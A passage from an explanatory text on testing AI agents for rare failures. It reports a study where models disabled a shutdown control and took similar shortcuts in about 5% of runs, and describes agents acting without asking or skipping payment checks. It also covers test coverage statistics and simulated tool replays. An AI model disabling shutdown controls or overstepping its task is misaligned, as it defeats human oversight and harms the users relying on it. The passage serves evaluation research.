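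Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used a smaller design that they could run in full. They gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each in eight versions, and ran every combination three times. The models took a shortcut of the kind under study, such as disabling a shutdown control, in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Blocking the official way to finish the task raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing the importance of success had no comparable effect. Three runs are too few to estimate the rate for a single combination precisely. If a model takes no shortcut in three runs of one version of a task, its true rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual confidence level. The evidence therefore comes from averages across tasks and models.

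### Long conversations and tool use

Most of the tests described so far cover only one prompt and one response. In a conversation, the possibilities multiply with each turn. If a user could send any of 1,000 messages at each of ten turns, there would be 10³⁰ possible sequences, not counting the model's replies. An agent's behaviour also depends on the files, websites and tool results it encounters.

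Tests can have much less to cover if an agent keeps facing the same decisions. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) groups the points in agents' conversations into decision states and applies the rule of three. If 150 conversations in a row reach no new state, fewer than 2% of future conversations should reach one, with about 95% confidence. The count has to start again when the mix of tasks changes. The result covers only which states agents reach, so an agent could still behave in a new way in a familiar state.

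In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for agent failures that existing safety benchmarks miss. They had a language model list realistic sequences of tool calls and ways each could go wrong. For example, an agent might pick one of several matching accounts without asking, use an out-of-date account number, or fail to check that a payment went through. The model then turned these into test cases with different users and circumstances.

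To decide which failures were new, Chen and colleagues derived safety rules from each benchmark's failures and gave them to the agent, rather than judging how similar two cases sounded. If the agent still failed a new case, they counted it as uncovered by the benchmark. Across three benchmarks and 12 environments, more than 20% of the new cases were uncovered. This is a share of the cases their generator wrote, not a failure rate in use or a share of all possible failures. The count may also include cases where the agent ignored a relevant rule. The researchers don't claim completeness, because the space of unsafe interactions has no limit.

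Replaying real use is harder for agents than for chatbots because an agent's task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model repeat those calls on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

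Tests that replay old sessions can still miss failures that depend on a new ability. If a developer gives a model its first payment tool, past sessions contain no payments to replay, so a larger sample of them would not help. Williams and colleagues warn that importance sampling might not find such failures either, if the old conversations give the model too little reason to use the new tool.
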